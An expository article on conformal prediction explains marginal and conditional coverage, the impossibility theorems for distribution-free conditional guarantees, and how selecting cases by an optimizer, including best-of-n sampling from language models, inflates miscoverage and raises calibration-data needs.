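# Distribution-free prediction guarantees when an optimizer chooses the input

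## Prediction sets, coverage and how an input comes to be chosen

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the forecasts of any predictive model into prediction sets. A prediction set contains the outcomes considered plausible for a given input. It is a range when the outcome is a number and a list of labels when the outcome is a category. Miscoverage occurs when the true outcome falls outside the set, and the user chooses the permitted miscoverage rate, α, beforehand. With α = 0.1, the sets should contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s, and many statisticians and machine-learning researchers have taken it up over roughly the last decade, as Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas recount in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026).

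Distribution-free prediction guarantees are appealing because they work even with a model nobody understands and require almost no assumptions about the data. But the stated coverage rate holds on average over the cases that turn up, so it is less useful than it sounds once a person or program starts choosing the cases.

### Building a prediction set

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used version in practice. Suppose a doctor wants to tell each patient how much a drug will lower their blood pressure, and has records of earlier patients who took it. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) describe the procedure in four steps in their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

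1. Split the records in two and fit a model f̂ to the first part, by any technique at all.
2. The second part is the calibration data: n patients whom the model has not seen, with known inputs Xᵢ and known outcomes Yᵢ. For each of them compute the residual Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − f̂(Xᵢ)|, the size of the model's error.
3. Sort the residuals and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q̂.
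4. For a new patient with input x, report the range from f̂(x) − q̂ to f̂(x) + q̂.

For example, a model's errors on nine calibration patients might be 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 13 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). With α = 0.2, the formula gives ⌈0.8 × 10⌉ = 8, so q̂ is the eighth smallest error, 8 mmHg. If the model forecasts that a new patient's blood pressure will fall by 12 mmHg, the prediction set runs from 4 to 20 mmHg.

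A doctor who wanted 95% instead would need the tenth smallest of nine errors, which doesn't exist. By convention, q̂ is then infinite and the prediction set contains every number. A finite range at 95% requires at least 19 calibration patients.

Suppose the nine calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in whatever order they are listed. Then, leaving ties aside, the new patient's error, which is still unknown, is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors. The prediction set contains the true outcome exactly when the new error is no larger than the eighth smallest calibration error, which happens exactly when the new error is among the eight smallest of all ten. The probability of this is 8/10, or 80%. The argument doesn't depend on the outcome being blood pressure or on how good the model is.

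The same count works for any n. Let k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. If there are no ties and k ≤ n, the set contains the outcome with probability exactly k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise this probability.

The calibration patients have to be new to the model. A model tends to fit its own training cases too closely, so its errors on them would be too small, and the new patient's error would rank near the top too often. (An older variant, full conformal prediction, avoids splitting the data by refitting the model once for every outcome the new patient might have, which takes much more computation.) The argument also holds if the residual is replaced by any other score of how badly a case fits, as long as the user fixes the score before looking at the calibration data. For a model that sorts cases into categories, a common choice is the negative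 of the probability that the model gave to the label, and the prediction set is then the list of all labels with a high enough probability. A bad model or a poorly chosen score still gives 80% coverage, but the prediction sets may be too wide to be of much use to the doctor.

### Marginal and conditional coverage

What the rank argument establishes is marginal coverage:

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α,

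where C(Xₙ₊₁) is the prediction set for the new case. The probability in this formula runs over everything random: the draw of the calibration data, the draw of the new input and the draw of its outcome. So there are two averages here besides the luck of the outcome itself, one over calibration data and one over inputs.

The guarantee averages over calibration sets, and how much any one set's coverage differs from the target depends mostly on sample size. For independent draws without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the variance of coverage across calibration sets is α(1 − α)/(n + 2) when (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number. In the example, the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points around 80% with nine calibration patients, and would be 1.3 points with 999.

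More calibration patients do nothing comparable for the average over inputs. The stronger property, conditional coverage, removes that average by fixing the input:

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ₊₁ = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x,

where "almost every" allows exceptions that together have probability zero. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, show the gap between the two with the doctor and the drug. The doctor's ranges can be right for 95% of all patients who come to the clinic and right for 0% of those under 25. Some arithmetic makes it concrete. If the under-25s are 4% of patients, and the ranges hold for 99% of everyone else, overall coverage is 0.96 × 0.99, a little over 95%. Marginal coverage is intact, and every single young patient has received a wrong range.

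A clinic's model fitted mostly to older patients may predict poorly for younger ones. If the calibration patients are mostly older too, the resulting q̂ will suit older patients and may be too small for younger ones. A score that lets the width vary, for instance by dividing each residual by an estimate of how noisy outcomes are for similar patients, can make coverage more even across ages. How much it helps depends on how good that estimate is, and the guarantee is still marginal.

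Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the ordinary prediction interval of linear regression has conditional coverage, at every x and at exactly the stated rate, if outcomes follow a linear model with normal noise of constant spread. Without some assumption of this kind, a method can't guarantee conditional coverage and also keep its prediction sets finite in expected length when inputs vary continuously, as Vovk proved in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014.

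### What "distribution-free" still assumes

A guarantee is distribution-free if it is valid for every data distribution. Split conformal prediction requires exchangeability, meaning that the test case must come about in the same way as the calibration cases. Tibshirani and colleagues stress that validity requires nothing else of the data. The method does not assume a bell curve, smoothness, a correct model or a large sample. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite list, such as patients taken at random from a register. But if the doctor calibrates at a city clinic and then moves to a nursing home, there is no longer any reason to expect the new patient's error to be equally likely to take each place in the ranking, so 80% coverage is no longer guaranteed.

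Even a small intervention can break the assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an exercise in which an analyst has two models, each with its own valid prediction sets. The analyst picks the model with the smaller average squared error on the calibration data and uses its sets. Coverage of at least 1 − α is then no longer guaranteed, even though the data are exchangeable and each model's sets were valid on their own. The analyst may have picked that model partly because its errors on those particular patients happened to be small, and those same errors then determine the width of its sets.

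### When something picks the case

An optimizer is any process that searches over inputs or actions and picks the one its score ranks best. Unlike the analyst in that exercise, who chose between models, an optimizer chooses the case itself. Instead of seeing the next patient to arrive, the clinic might run a program through a register of 10,000 people and call in the one with the largest forecast fall in blood pressure. The program might also pick an action for a given patient, such as the dose with the best forecast. This changes which patients and doses turn up, although the probabilities of the outcomes for a given patient on a given dose stay the same. The rank argument depended on patients and doses turning up in the same way as before.

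In principle, the search could raise or lower coverage. In the earlier clinic example, coverage is 99% if the search favours patients over 25 and zero if it favours patients under 25. Both outcomes are compatible with marginal coverage of 95%. But there is a general reason to fear that coverage will fall.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Someone who ranks options by estimated value and takes the top one should expect to get less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased (right on average). Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces the paper's smallest example, in which two equally good options each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the two errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision-maker then takes an option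 whose estimate is too high, although each estimate taken alone is too high only half the time. With equally good options and normal errors, the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates for three options and 1.54 for ten.

In the general case, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and the truly best option's true value is at least as high as the chosen option's. The overestimate on the chosen option is therefore at least as large as the error on the truly best option. That error averages zero, so the overestimate averages zero or more.

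The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values differ a lot, because the best option then tends to be chosen, but it shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. For three options with true values one standard deviation apart, the paper gave an average overestimate of 0.22 standard deviations, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54. Correlated errors also reduce the overestimate, since an error common to all the options doesn't affect which one is chosen.

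When some estimates are less accurate than others, choosing the option with the highest estimate also tends to favour those with the least accurate estimates. A commenter on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins, each with a number on the lid. One box holds 50 coins, and its lid correctly reads 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their numbers are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Someone who chooses by the lids takes that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

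Unlike a single-number forecast, a prediction set allows for error. But its width is based on the model's errors on patients who arrived at random, whereas the patient with the highest forecast out of 10,000 was selected for that forecast. This selection affects only part of the error. The program ranks patients by forecast without using their outcomes, so it cannot seek out a patient who will simply have bad luck with the drug. It can, without anyone intending it, find a patient about whom the model is wrong. The prediction set may remain reliable if the model is about equally accurate everywhere and most of the error in the population is luck, but it may not if the model is much less accurate for some patients and the search is wide enough to find them.

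Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which is to state a prior distribution for the true values and use it to pull the high estimates down before ranking anything. With the right distributions, this removes the disappointment. Ben-Haim asks where those distributions would come from. The question is awkward here because conformal prediction was attractive for not requiring any. Can a guarantee that assumes so little bound the error of what an optimizer picks?

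## What the impossibility theorems prove

With conditional coverage, the clinic could let a program choose a patient from the register by any rule that doesn't use the data behind the prediction sets. The chosen patient's set would still contain the outcome with probability at least 1 − α.

But Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can promise it for every distribution. Barber and colleagues' exact statement of the result uses the term "atom", which means an input value with positive probability, so that patients with exactly that value keep turning up. Age in whole years has atoms, while a list of twenty laboratory measurements, each on a continuous scale, has none.

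If a method has conditional coverage at level 1 − α for every data distribution, then under every distribution P, its prediction set has infinite expected length at almost every input that is not an atom of P.

A trivial method achieves conditional coverage. For every patient, it reports the whole number line with probability 1 − α and the empty set with probability α. The reported set contains the true outcome exactly 1 − α of the time at every input, but the doctor learns nothing from it. By the theorem, other methods with conditional coverage are about as uninformative.

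Angelopoulos and colleagues draw attention to the words "under every distribution". The theorem implies that a method whose guarantee holds for badly behaved populations gives useless ranges even for populations in which outcomes vary smoothly from patient to patient. No such method can give narrow ranges in the smooth case and very wide ones only when the data are badly behaved.

### The proof

The argument is short, and most later results in this area reuse its central idea. Angelopoulos and colleagues present it in roughly these steps for a method that uses n records.

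1. Pick a patient profile x that is not an atom, and any outcome y, however absurd. It could be a fall in blood pressure of 500 mmHg.
2. Imagine a second population, P′, that is almost the same as the real one. With probability 1 − ε a patient comes from P as before. With probability ε the patient has exactly the profile x and exactly the outcome y.
3. In P′ the profile x has positive probability, and practically everyone who has it gets the outcome y, since P itself supplies no such patients. The method has conditional coverage for every distribution, P′ included. So when its records come from P′, its set at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α.
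4. The chance that any of the n records is one of the added patients is at most nε. Without them, the records are simply n draws from P. Switching from P′ back to P therefore changes the probability of any event about the records by at most nε, and under P the set at x contains y with probability at least 1 − α − nε.
5. This holds for every ε above zero, however small, so the probability is at least 1 − α.

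With 1,000 records, α = 0.05 and ε = one in ten million, step 4 gives 0.9499. Collecting more records doesn't help, because for any number of records, a small enough ε would go undetected.

The expected length of the set at x is the integral, over all real y, of the probability that the set contains y. That probability is at least 1 − α for every y, so the expected length is infinite.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. This is stronger than showing that its average length is infinite, because an infinite average could come from sets that are usually short and very occasionally enormous. On average, the set misses at most a fraction α of any window of outcomes of width a + b. But a set whose total length is a or less must miss at least b of the window, so such short sets can occur with probability at most α(a + b)/b. As b grows,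 this bound tends to α for any a. At α = 0.05, the doctor therefore gets a set of infinite length at least 95% of the time.

A similar limit applies when the possible outcomes are finite in number or bounded. If the outcome is one of K labels, the expected number of labels in the prediction set is the sum of each label's probability of being included. Each probability is at least 1 − α, so the sum is at least (1 − α)K. A program that sorts photographs of skin into 1,000 diagnoses would have to list at least 950 of them on average to guarantee 95% coverage at every photograph. Likewise, if an outcome must lie between 0 and 100, the expected length of the prediction set is at least 95 at the same coverage level.

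### The same result from hypothesis testing

Tibshirani and colleagues derive these bounds differently, using a theorem on hypothesis tests that Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Le Cam. They treat a prediction set as the set of candidate outcomes that a series of tests doesn't reject. The test for each outcome y checks whether the records, together with a new patient who has input x and outcome y, could have come from one of the permitted distributions.

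A test can wrongly reject the true outcome, which is miscoverage, or fail to reject a fake one. The user caps the probability of miscoverage at α. If we draw a fake outcome uniformly from a bounded range, the probability that the prediction set contains it is the set's size divided by the size of the range. So the expected size of the set is the size of the range times the probability that the test fails to reject a fake. Small sets therefore require a test with high power, meaning a high probability of rejecting fakes.

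By Kraft's theorem, power cannot exceed α plus the total variation distance between the distribution of the fakes and the nearest permitted distribution or mixture of permitted distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Conditional coverage permits many distributions, including that of a population that matches P everywhere except at the input x, where outcomes are uniform over the range. Because x is not an atom, records from this population have the same distribution as records from P. A new patient at x with a uniformly drawn outcome is therefore a fake if the population is P and genuine if it is the altered one, but the data have the same distribution in both cases. The distance is therefore zero, so the power is at most α and the expected size is at least (1 − α) times the size of the range.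 For outcomes on the whole number line, the same argument applies to wider and wider windows.

This version needs no ε because Tibshirani and colleagues require coverage at every input in the support of the distribution, roughly every input with patients arbitrarily close to it. The more usual requirement is coverage at "almost every" input, which could allow the one altered point to be an exception. The earlier proof prevents this by giving that point a small positive probability.

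Tibshirani and colleagues present the impossibility as well known. Their derivation shows that it is a special case of the older fact that no test can distinguish between two hypotheses that produce the same data. This helps explain why a better model or score cannot remove the impossibility.

The same approach also gives a positive result about marginal coverage, close versions of which Hoff published in 2023 and Koning and van Meer in 2025. Among all methods with marginal coverage for every exchangeable distribution, the smallest sets on average come from a conformal method whose score is one divided by the probability density of the outcome given the input. (Nobody knows this density in practice, so a model has to estimate it.)

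But sets that are as small as possible on average tend to have uneven coverage. Suppose outcomes vary around a perfect forecast with normal noise, with a standard deviation of 1 mmHg for half of the patients and 3 mmHg for the other half. A doctor who wants 90% coverage could give each half its own 90% range, with an average length of 6.6 mmHg. The shortest ranges with 90% coverage overall average 6.3 mmHg, but they cover 96% of outcomes in the steadier half and only 84% in the more variable half. A clinic that tunes its ranges to be short makes them about 5% shorter on average, but lowers coverage for the patients who are hardest to predict.

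### Coverage for every group above a certain size

Perhaps coverage at every single input is too much to ask. Barber and colleagues study a weaker property, approximate conditional coverage, which protects groups instead of individual inputs:

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ₊₁ ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α for every distribution and every group G of inputs with P(Xₙ₊₁ ∈ G) ≥ δ.

Setting δ = 1 gives marginal coverage, and requiring the property for all δ above zero gives conditional coverage. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the doctor's ranges would have to be right for 95% of patients in any group that makes up at least a tenth of the clinic's population, however the group is defined.

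Smaller groups would also get some protection. Suppose the under-25s are 4% of patients. Adding another 6% of patients to them makes a group of 10%. If the ranges were wrong for a fraction m of the under-25s, they would be wrong for at least 0.4m of this larger group. That can't exceed 5%, so m is at most 12.5%. The same calculation gives no protection to a group of 0.5% of patients or fewer, so it gives none to a single patient chosen by a program.

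A simple way to get approximate conditional coverage is to run any method with marginal coverage at the stricter miscoverage rate αδ. The ranges are then wrong for at most a fraction αδ of all patients. Even if all these errors fell in one group containing a fraction δ of patients, the error rate in that group would be αδ/δ = α. In the example, the clinic would use 99.5% ranges instead of 95% ones.

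This method widens the ranges for everyone without trying to find out which patients are hard to predict. Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method does better when no single input value has positive probability.

Their proof turns a guarantee about groups of inputs into a guarantee about outcomes. Suppose we draw a list of M patients from the population, then draw the clinic's n records and the new patient at random from the list, with replacement. If M is much larger than n², the same patient will almost never come up twice, and the clinic can't tell that its records came from a list rather than directly from the population. (With 1,000 records and a list of a billion patients, the chance of any repeat is about 0.0005.) No two patients on the list have the same input, so any collection of them is also a group of inputs, even if someone chose them by looking at the outcomes.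 The guarantee therefore covers any collection that makes up at least δ of the list.

In the population, this means that the set must contain the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α even among the tenth of patients whose outcomes turned out most extreme. This is a strange requirement for a forecast. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that when noise is standard normal, a range of 1.96 on either side of the true average has 95% coverage at every input, but zero coverage among the patients whose outcomes fell outside it. Someone who knew the distribution could reasonably use that range, but a method that has to be valid for all distributions can't.

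The required width follows from how many patients a method can miss. Suppose, for simplicity, that the method's set at each input hardly changes from one batch of records to the next. All the patients it misses can then be put in a group with enough others to make up a share δ of the population. The method can miss at most a fraction α of this group, and hence at most a fraction αδ of all patients. So its marginal coverage must be at least 1 − αδ, the level the simple method used.

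Sets that vary at random leave slightly more room, and this is where a constant c, between 0 and 1, comes in. A method could run at the still stricter coverage level 1 − cαδ, report the resulting set with probability (1 − α)/(1 − cα), and otherwise report the empty set. In any group with share δ, the strict set has coverage of at least 1 − cα, and multiplying the two gives 1 − α. With c = 1 the method never reports the empty set and is just the simple method. With c = 0 it reports everything or nothing, like the trivial set. The full theorem allows for all of these:

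expected length ≥ the smallest value, over c from 0 to 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ).

L(1 − t) is the shortest expected length that a statistician who knew the distribution could achieve with marginal coverage 1 − t. Split conformal prediction comes close to this lower bound in favourable cases, such as when the model learns the true average outcome and the noise has the same symmetric, single-peaked shape for all patients.

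The size of this penalty depends on the noise. The figures below use α = 0.05 and c = 1, which gives the smallest bound for both types of noise shown. Cauchy noise has a single peak, like normal noise, but extreme values are so common that it has no mean.

| Smallest group protected (δ) | Marginal coverage needed | Fewest calibration patients for a finite range | Half-width, standard normal noise | Half-width, standard Cauchy noise |
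|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 19 | 1.96 | 12.7 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 199 | 2.81 | 127 |
| 1% | 99.95% | 1,999 | 3.48 | 1,273 |
| 0.1% | 99.995% | 19,999 | 4.06 | 12,732 |

Barber and colleagues call the simple method unsatisfactory because its ranges will generally be extremely wide. This is true with Cauchy noise, where protecting every group that makes up a tenth of the population makes the ranges ten times as wide. With normal noise, the same protection makes them only 43% wider, and a clinic could protect every group that makes up a thousandth of its patients with ranges about twice as wide as usual. If the noise is uniform over a fixed interval, the smallest value comes at c = 0 and is no larger than the ordinary length, so the theorem implies no extra width.

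The clinic doesn't know which type of noise it has, so it has to learn about the extremes from its own records. With the fewest calibration patients in the table, the largest error among those patients determines the range. The amount of data needed therefore grows in proportion to 1/δ, even when the ranges stay fairly narrow.

The theorem concerns guarantees that must hold for every sufficiently large group, including groups nobody would think to define. Barber and colleagues also show that useful prediction sets are possible when the guarantee covers only a simple enough family of groups.

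### Averages and probabilities

A program that ranks patients by expected benefit could use the average outcome among patients with the same profile, or the probability that such a patient has a side effect, instead of a range for one person's outcome. These quantities don't include the chance variation in individual outcomes, so one might hope to estimate them precisely with enough data.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For every distribution, the interval must contain a new patient's true probability at least 1 − α of the time. Although this guarantee is only marginal, meaning averaged over patients, any interval that meets it must also contain the outcome itself, coded as 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − α if the inputs have no atoms.

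The long list of patients from the previous proof helps explain why. Suppose every patient in the population has a 50% risk of a side effect. On the list, each profile belongs to one patient, who either had the side effect or didn't, so if the list were the whole population, the true probability at that profile would be 1 or 0. We can't tell from the records whether they came from the list or from the original population, so the interval has to allow for both.

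The intervals therefore stay wide. When every patient has the same risk t, with t above α and no more than one half, Barber shows that the expected length is at least 1 − α/(2t). At α = 0.05 this is 0.95 for a risk of 50% and 0.75 for a risk of 10%. For risks below α the bound is t/(2α), so the intervals for a 2% risk still average at least 0.2 in length. These bounds do not depend on the number of records. A clinic with ten million patients, all with a 10% risk, could estimate that risk very precisely if it assumed that everyone had the same risk, but without some such assumption its intervals would still average at least 0.75 in length.

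Recorded profiles sometimes repeat, and Lee and Barber's *Distribution-free inference for regression* shows how much repetition is needed for intervals to shrink towards zero length as data accumulate. The intervals are for the average outcome given the input, with outcomes between 0 and 1 and coverage again averaged over patients. Let M be the number of distinct profiles needed to account for most of the population, and n the sample size. The intervals can shrink towards zero if M is much smaller than n², but not if it is much larger. When they can, the best possible length is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2).

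The threshold is n² because the estimate relies on pairs of records that share a profile. Suppose a million profiles are equally common and the clinic has 10,000 records. At least 99% of the profiles never appear in the records, but about 50 pairs of records share a profile. For each pair, one can subtract the model's estimate of the average outcome from each patient's outcome and multiply the two differences. The luck in the two outcomes is independent and cancels out on average, which leaves the square of the model's error. A few dozen such pairs give a rough estimate of how wrong the model is across the population, including at profiles that aren't in the records, but not of how wrong it is at the one profile that a program picks.

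Lee and Barber find that their lower bound stays the same even if the distribution of inputs is known exactly, because the difficulty lies entirely in how outcomes depend on inputs. A complete register of patients would therefore not help a clinic here. If outcomes have no known upper and lower limits, the interval for the average must contain any given number, however large, with probability at least 1 − α. This is because a tiny chance of an enormous outcome can change the average by any amount, and the records will probably include no such outcome.

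### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility of conditional coverage applies to inputs that don't recur. If the clinic records only sex and four age bands, there are eight possible inputs, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that conditional coverage is easy to obtain. The clinic computes a separate q̂ for each input, using only the calibration patients with that input. Each input therefore needs at least 19 calibration patients for a finite range at 95%. The impossibility proof fails here at step 4, because changing the outcomes of an eighth of all patients would be obvious from the records. The same procedure works for groups that the clinic defines in advance, such as the under-25s, although coverage within each group is again an average over its patients.

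The theorem still matters when inputs are stored on a computer, even though limited precision makes every recorded input, strictly speaking, an atom. If a profile has probability p, one can run the proof by changing the outcomes at that profile alone. With n records, the prediction set there must then contain any given outcome with probability at least 1 − α − np. For a profile that one patient in ten million has, and 1,000 records, this bound is 0.9499 at α = 0.05. The theorem's relevance therefore depends on how often the profile turns up in a sample of the size that the clinic has.

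The impossibility result also depends on making no assumptions about the population. The proof uses a second population in which patients with one exact profile have very different outcomes from everyone similar to them. A clinic that assumes outcomes change smoothly with the input rules out that population. Barber and colleagues mention a large literature, including Lei and Wasserman's own paper, in which methods achieve conditional coverage under smoothness conditions as the number of records tends to infinity. These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns a fixed number of records and a guarantee that holds for every distribution.

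The theorems don't show that any particular predictor is wrong about anyone. If a method's prediction sets have finite expected length, its coverage falls below 1 − α for some patients in some population, but the clinic's population may be nothing like that one. If the noise is the same for everyone and the model has learned the true averages almost perfectly, ordinary split conformal ranges will have close to 95% coverage for every patient in the register. But the clinic can't establish this from its records without assuming something about how outcomes depend on inputs. The patients added in step 2 of the proof are hypothetical, so a search through the real register will find bad predictions only if the model makes them.

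## How selection multiplies an average error rate

A program that searches the register follows a selection rule, a function that determines which candidate the clinic acts on. Ideally, the clinic could promise coverage of at least 1 − α for the chosen patient under every selection rule that doesn't use the calibration data. Conditional coverage is both necessary and sufficient for this promise, so only trivial prediction sets can satisfy it when the input distribution has no atoms.

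### A guarantee for every selection rule

A method that keeps the promise for every rule and every population must have conditional coverage, meaning that in every population its coverage is at least 1 − α for every group of inputs with positive probability. Suppose coverage were below 1 − α for one such group. A rule could pass over patients until someone from that group arrives, then pick that person. The chosen patient would be a random draw from the group, so coverage for the chosen patient would be below 1 − α, which would break the promise.

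This is an inference from the impossibility theorems, which concern fixed inputs and don't mention search. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, state the equivalence behind it. Coverage is exactly 1 − α at every input if and only if

E[f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every measurable function f,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the set contains the outcome and 0 otherwise. A non-negative f describes a selection rule, with f(x) proportional to how strongly the rule favours input x. If the equation has to hold only for constant f, it reduces to marginal coverage.

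This argument doesn't require knowing where the method fails. A guarantee for all selection rules must cover the rule that happens to pick only from the bad group, even if no one would think of using it.

If inputs have no atoms, a method with distribution-free conditional coverage has coverage of at least 1 − α at every profile, although the definition requires it only at "almost every input". The guarantee therefore holds even if a rule always picks one exact profile that has probability zero. The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows that the set at any profile contains any given outcome with probability at least 1 − α, and a new patient's outcome is independent of the calibration data. The same result makes the method's sets trivial at every profile.

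### Promises about fewer rules

The clinic can do much better if it announces a single rule in advance. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) describes how to reweight the calibration data to match the patients that the rule picks. If the rule picks smokers at twice their rate in the calibration data, the clinic gives each smoker's error twice the weight when it computes q̂. Coverage is then at least 1 − α for the patients that the rule picks. The rule can even concentrate on patients similar to one profile x₀, but this method requires a new set of ranges for each x₀.

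A guarantee can also cover a whole family of rules if the family is simple enough. The method of Gibbs and colleagues gives coverage for every group on a finite list, even when the groups overlap. Barber and colleagues allow infinite families and measure a family's complexity by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can divide in every possible way. For example, a program might consider only patients whose weighted sum of d measurements exceeds a threshold. The family of all such groups, over every choice of weights and threshold, has VC dimension d + 1.

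Suppose the clinic wants to protect every group of this kind that makes up at least a share δ of patients. With n calibration records, it can do so with ranges close to the best of their type if d + 1 is much smaller than δn/(log n)². With 20 measurements, δ = 0.1 and a million records, d + 1 is 21 and δn/(log n)² is about 520. But Barber and colleagues show that if there are more than twice as many measurements as records, a guarantee for all these groups, valid for any exchangeable data, is essentially no better than running an ordinary method at miscoverage αδ. So a guarantee for every linear score can be useful when there are few measurements and many records, but a program with a very flexible score may be able to pick out groups too complicated to protect this way.

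### Limiting how much a rule can favour an input

The rule in the impossibility argument may need to pass over a million patients before it finds one from the bad group. A program with fewer patients to choose from can't select rare cases as often, so the error rate among the patients it selects can be bounded for any rule, however complicated.

Let w(x) be the ratio between the probability of input x after selection and its probability in the calibration distribution, and suppose that w(x) never exceeds B. Let m(x) be the probability of miscoverage at x, averaged over calibration data. Then

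miscoverage after selection = E[w(X) m(X)] ≤ B × E[m(X)] ≤ Bα,

where the averages are over the calibration distribution. The first step reweights each input by how much more often the rule picks it. The last step is the ordinary marginal guarantee.

If the rule picks at random from a group that makes up a tenth of patients, w is 10 inside the group and zero outside it, so the bound is 10α. This is the earlier calculation for protecting groups, with B equal to 1/δ. Any method that guarantees coverage for every rule with ratio at most B must guarantee it within every group that makes up at least 1/B of patients. The lower bound of Barber and colleagues therefore applies here, and a distribution-free method can do essentially no better than running at miscoverage α/B.

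The Bα bound requires that selection leave the outcomes for a given input unchanged. It also requires that every input the rule might pick be possible in the calibration distribution. If a program designs a dose that no patient could have received before, no finite B exists.

The third condition is that the rule must not depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tempting way to break this condition. A developer uses the same data to estimate the risk of several candidate policies (ways of choosing actions) and deploys the most aggressive one that still looks safe. A guarantee that held for each fixed policy no longer holds for the chosen one, as with the analyst who chose between two models.

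### Choosing the best of N candidates

Suppose the program draws N patients independently from the population and picks the one with the highest score. *ExpBoN* (2026) gives the ratio w(x) for this kind of search as N times the probability that a candidate with input x beats the other N − 1. Since a probability is at most 1, B is at most N, and miscoverage for the chosen patient is at most Nα.

The ratio is this high only near the top of the ranking. If there are no ties, the ratio for a patient who scores higher than a share u of the population is N × uᴺ⁻¹. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) uses this formula. With N = 100, the ratio is 100 for the highest possible score but 0.62 at the 95th percentile. Half the time, the chosen patient comes from the top 0.7% of the population.

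The Nα bound also has a more elementary proof. The chosen patient's range can be wrong only if at least one of the N ranges is wrong, which has probability at most the sum of the N individual miscoverage probabilities. This proof doesn't require the candidates to be independent. The program could even use the calibration data or the outcomes themselves to choose a patient, as long as each candidate taken alone is exchangeable with the calibration patients.

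The gap between miscoverage and the bound depends on how the score relates to failure. Suppose the ranges are always wrong for 5% of patients and always right for everyone else. In the worst case, the model overestimates the drug's effect so much for those 5% that their forecasts exceed all the others. The program then picks one of them whenever the pool contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ᴺ, or about 40% for 10 candidates and 99% for 100.

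The table compares this case with two milder ones in which overall miscoverage is also 5%. In the first, the score is unrelated to failure. In the second, the probability of failure rises steadily with a patient's rank, from zero at the bottom to 10% at the top.

| Candidates (N) | Score unrelated to failure | Failure rises steadily to 10% at the top | Every failure outranks every success | Bound (N × 5%) |
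|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 6.7% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 9.1% | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 5% | 9.9% | 99% | none (over 100%) |

As N grows, miscoverage approaches the failure rate among the highest-scoring patients. A score unrelated to failure causes no inflation, however long the search. In the second case, miscoverage can at most double. Searching would make the ranges more reliable if all the failures were at the bottom of the ranking, but the optimizer's curse is a reason to worry about the top, because patients whose forecasts are too high tend to end up there. Gibbs and colleagues mention a similar possibility in drug discovery, where prediction sets can have marginal coverage and still understate the uncertainty about the most promising compounds.

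The same calculation applies to language models. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n answers from a reference model, scores them with a reward function and returns the highest-scoring one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of the result when there are finitely many possible answers and no two have the same reward. The formula implies that best-of-n can make an answer with probability p under the reference model at most (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p times as probable. This factor is never more than n or 1/p. In a search over 100 samples, an answer that the model gives a fifth of the time can become at most five times as common, but one that it gives once in a million draws can become almost 100 times as common. Search can therefore most multiply the probability of rare answers, which a test on randomly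 drawn samples is least likely to include.

### What a stricter guarantee costs in data

To guarantee miscoverage of at most 5% after choosing among 100 candidates, the clinic can set α to 0.05/100, or 0.0005. The range at level α is finite only if there are at least 1/α − 1 calibration patients, so the clinic needs at least 1,999. For N candidates, the same 5% guarantee requires at least 20N − 1 calibration patients.

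| Candidates (N) | α for a 5% guarantee | Fewest calibration patients for a finite range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 1,999 |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 199,999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 19,999,999 |

A clinic that searches its register of 10,000 people would therefore need outcomes from about 200,000 patients who have already taken the drug. A clinic can easily search more people than its calibration data can support, because another forecast takes almost no computation, while another calibration outcome requires treating someone and waiting for the result.

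For independent candidates, replacing Nα with the exact worst case, 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ, barely reduces the calibration data needed. With 100 candidates, the minimum falls from 1,999 points to 1,950.

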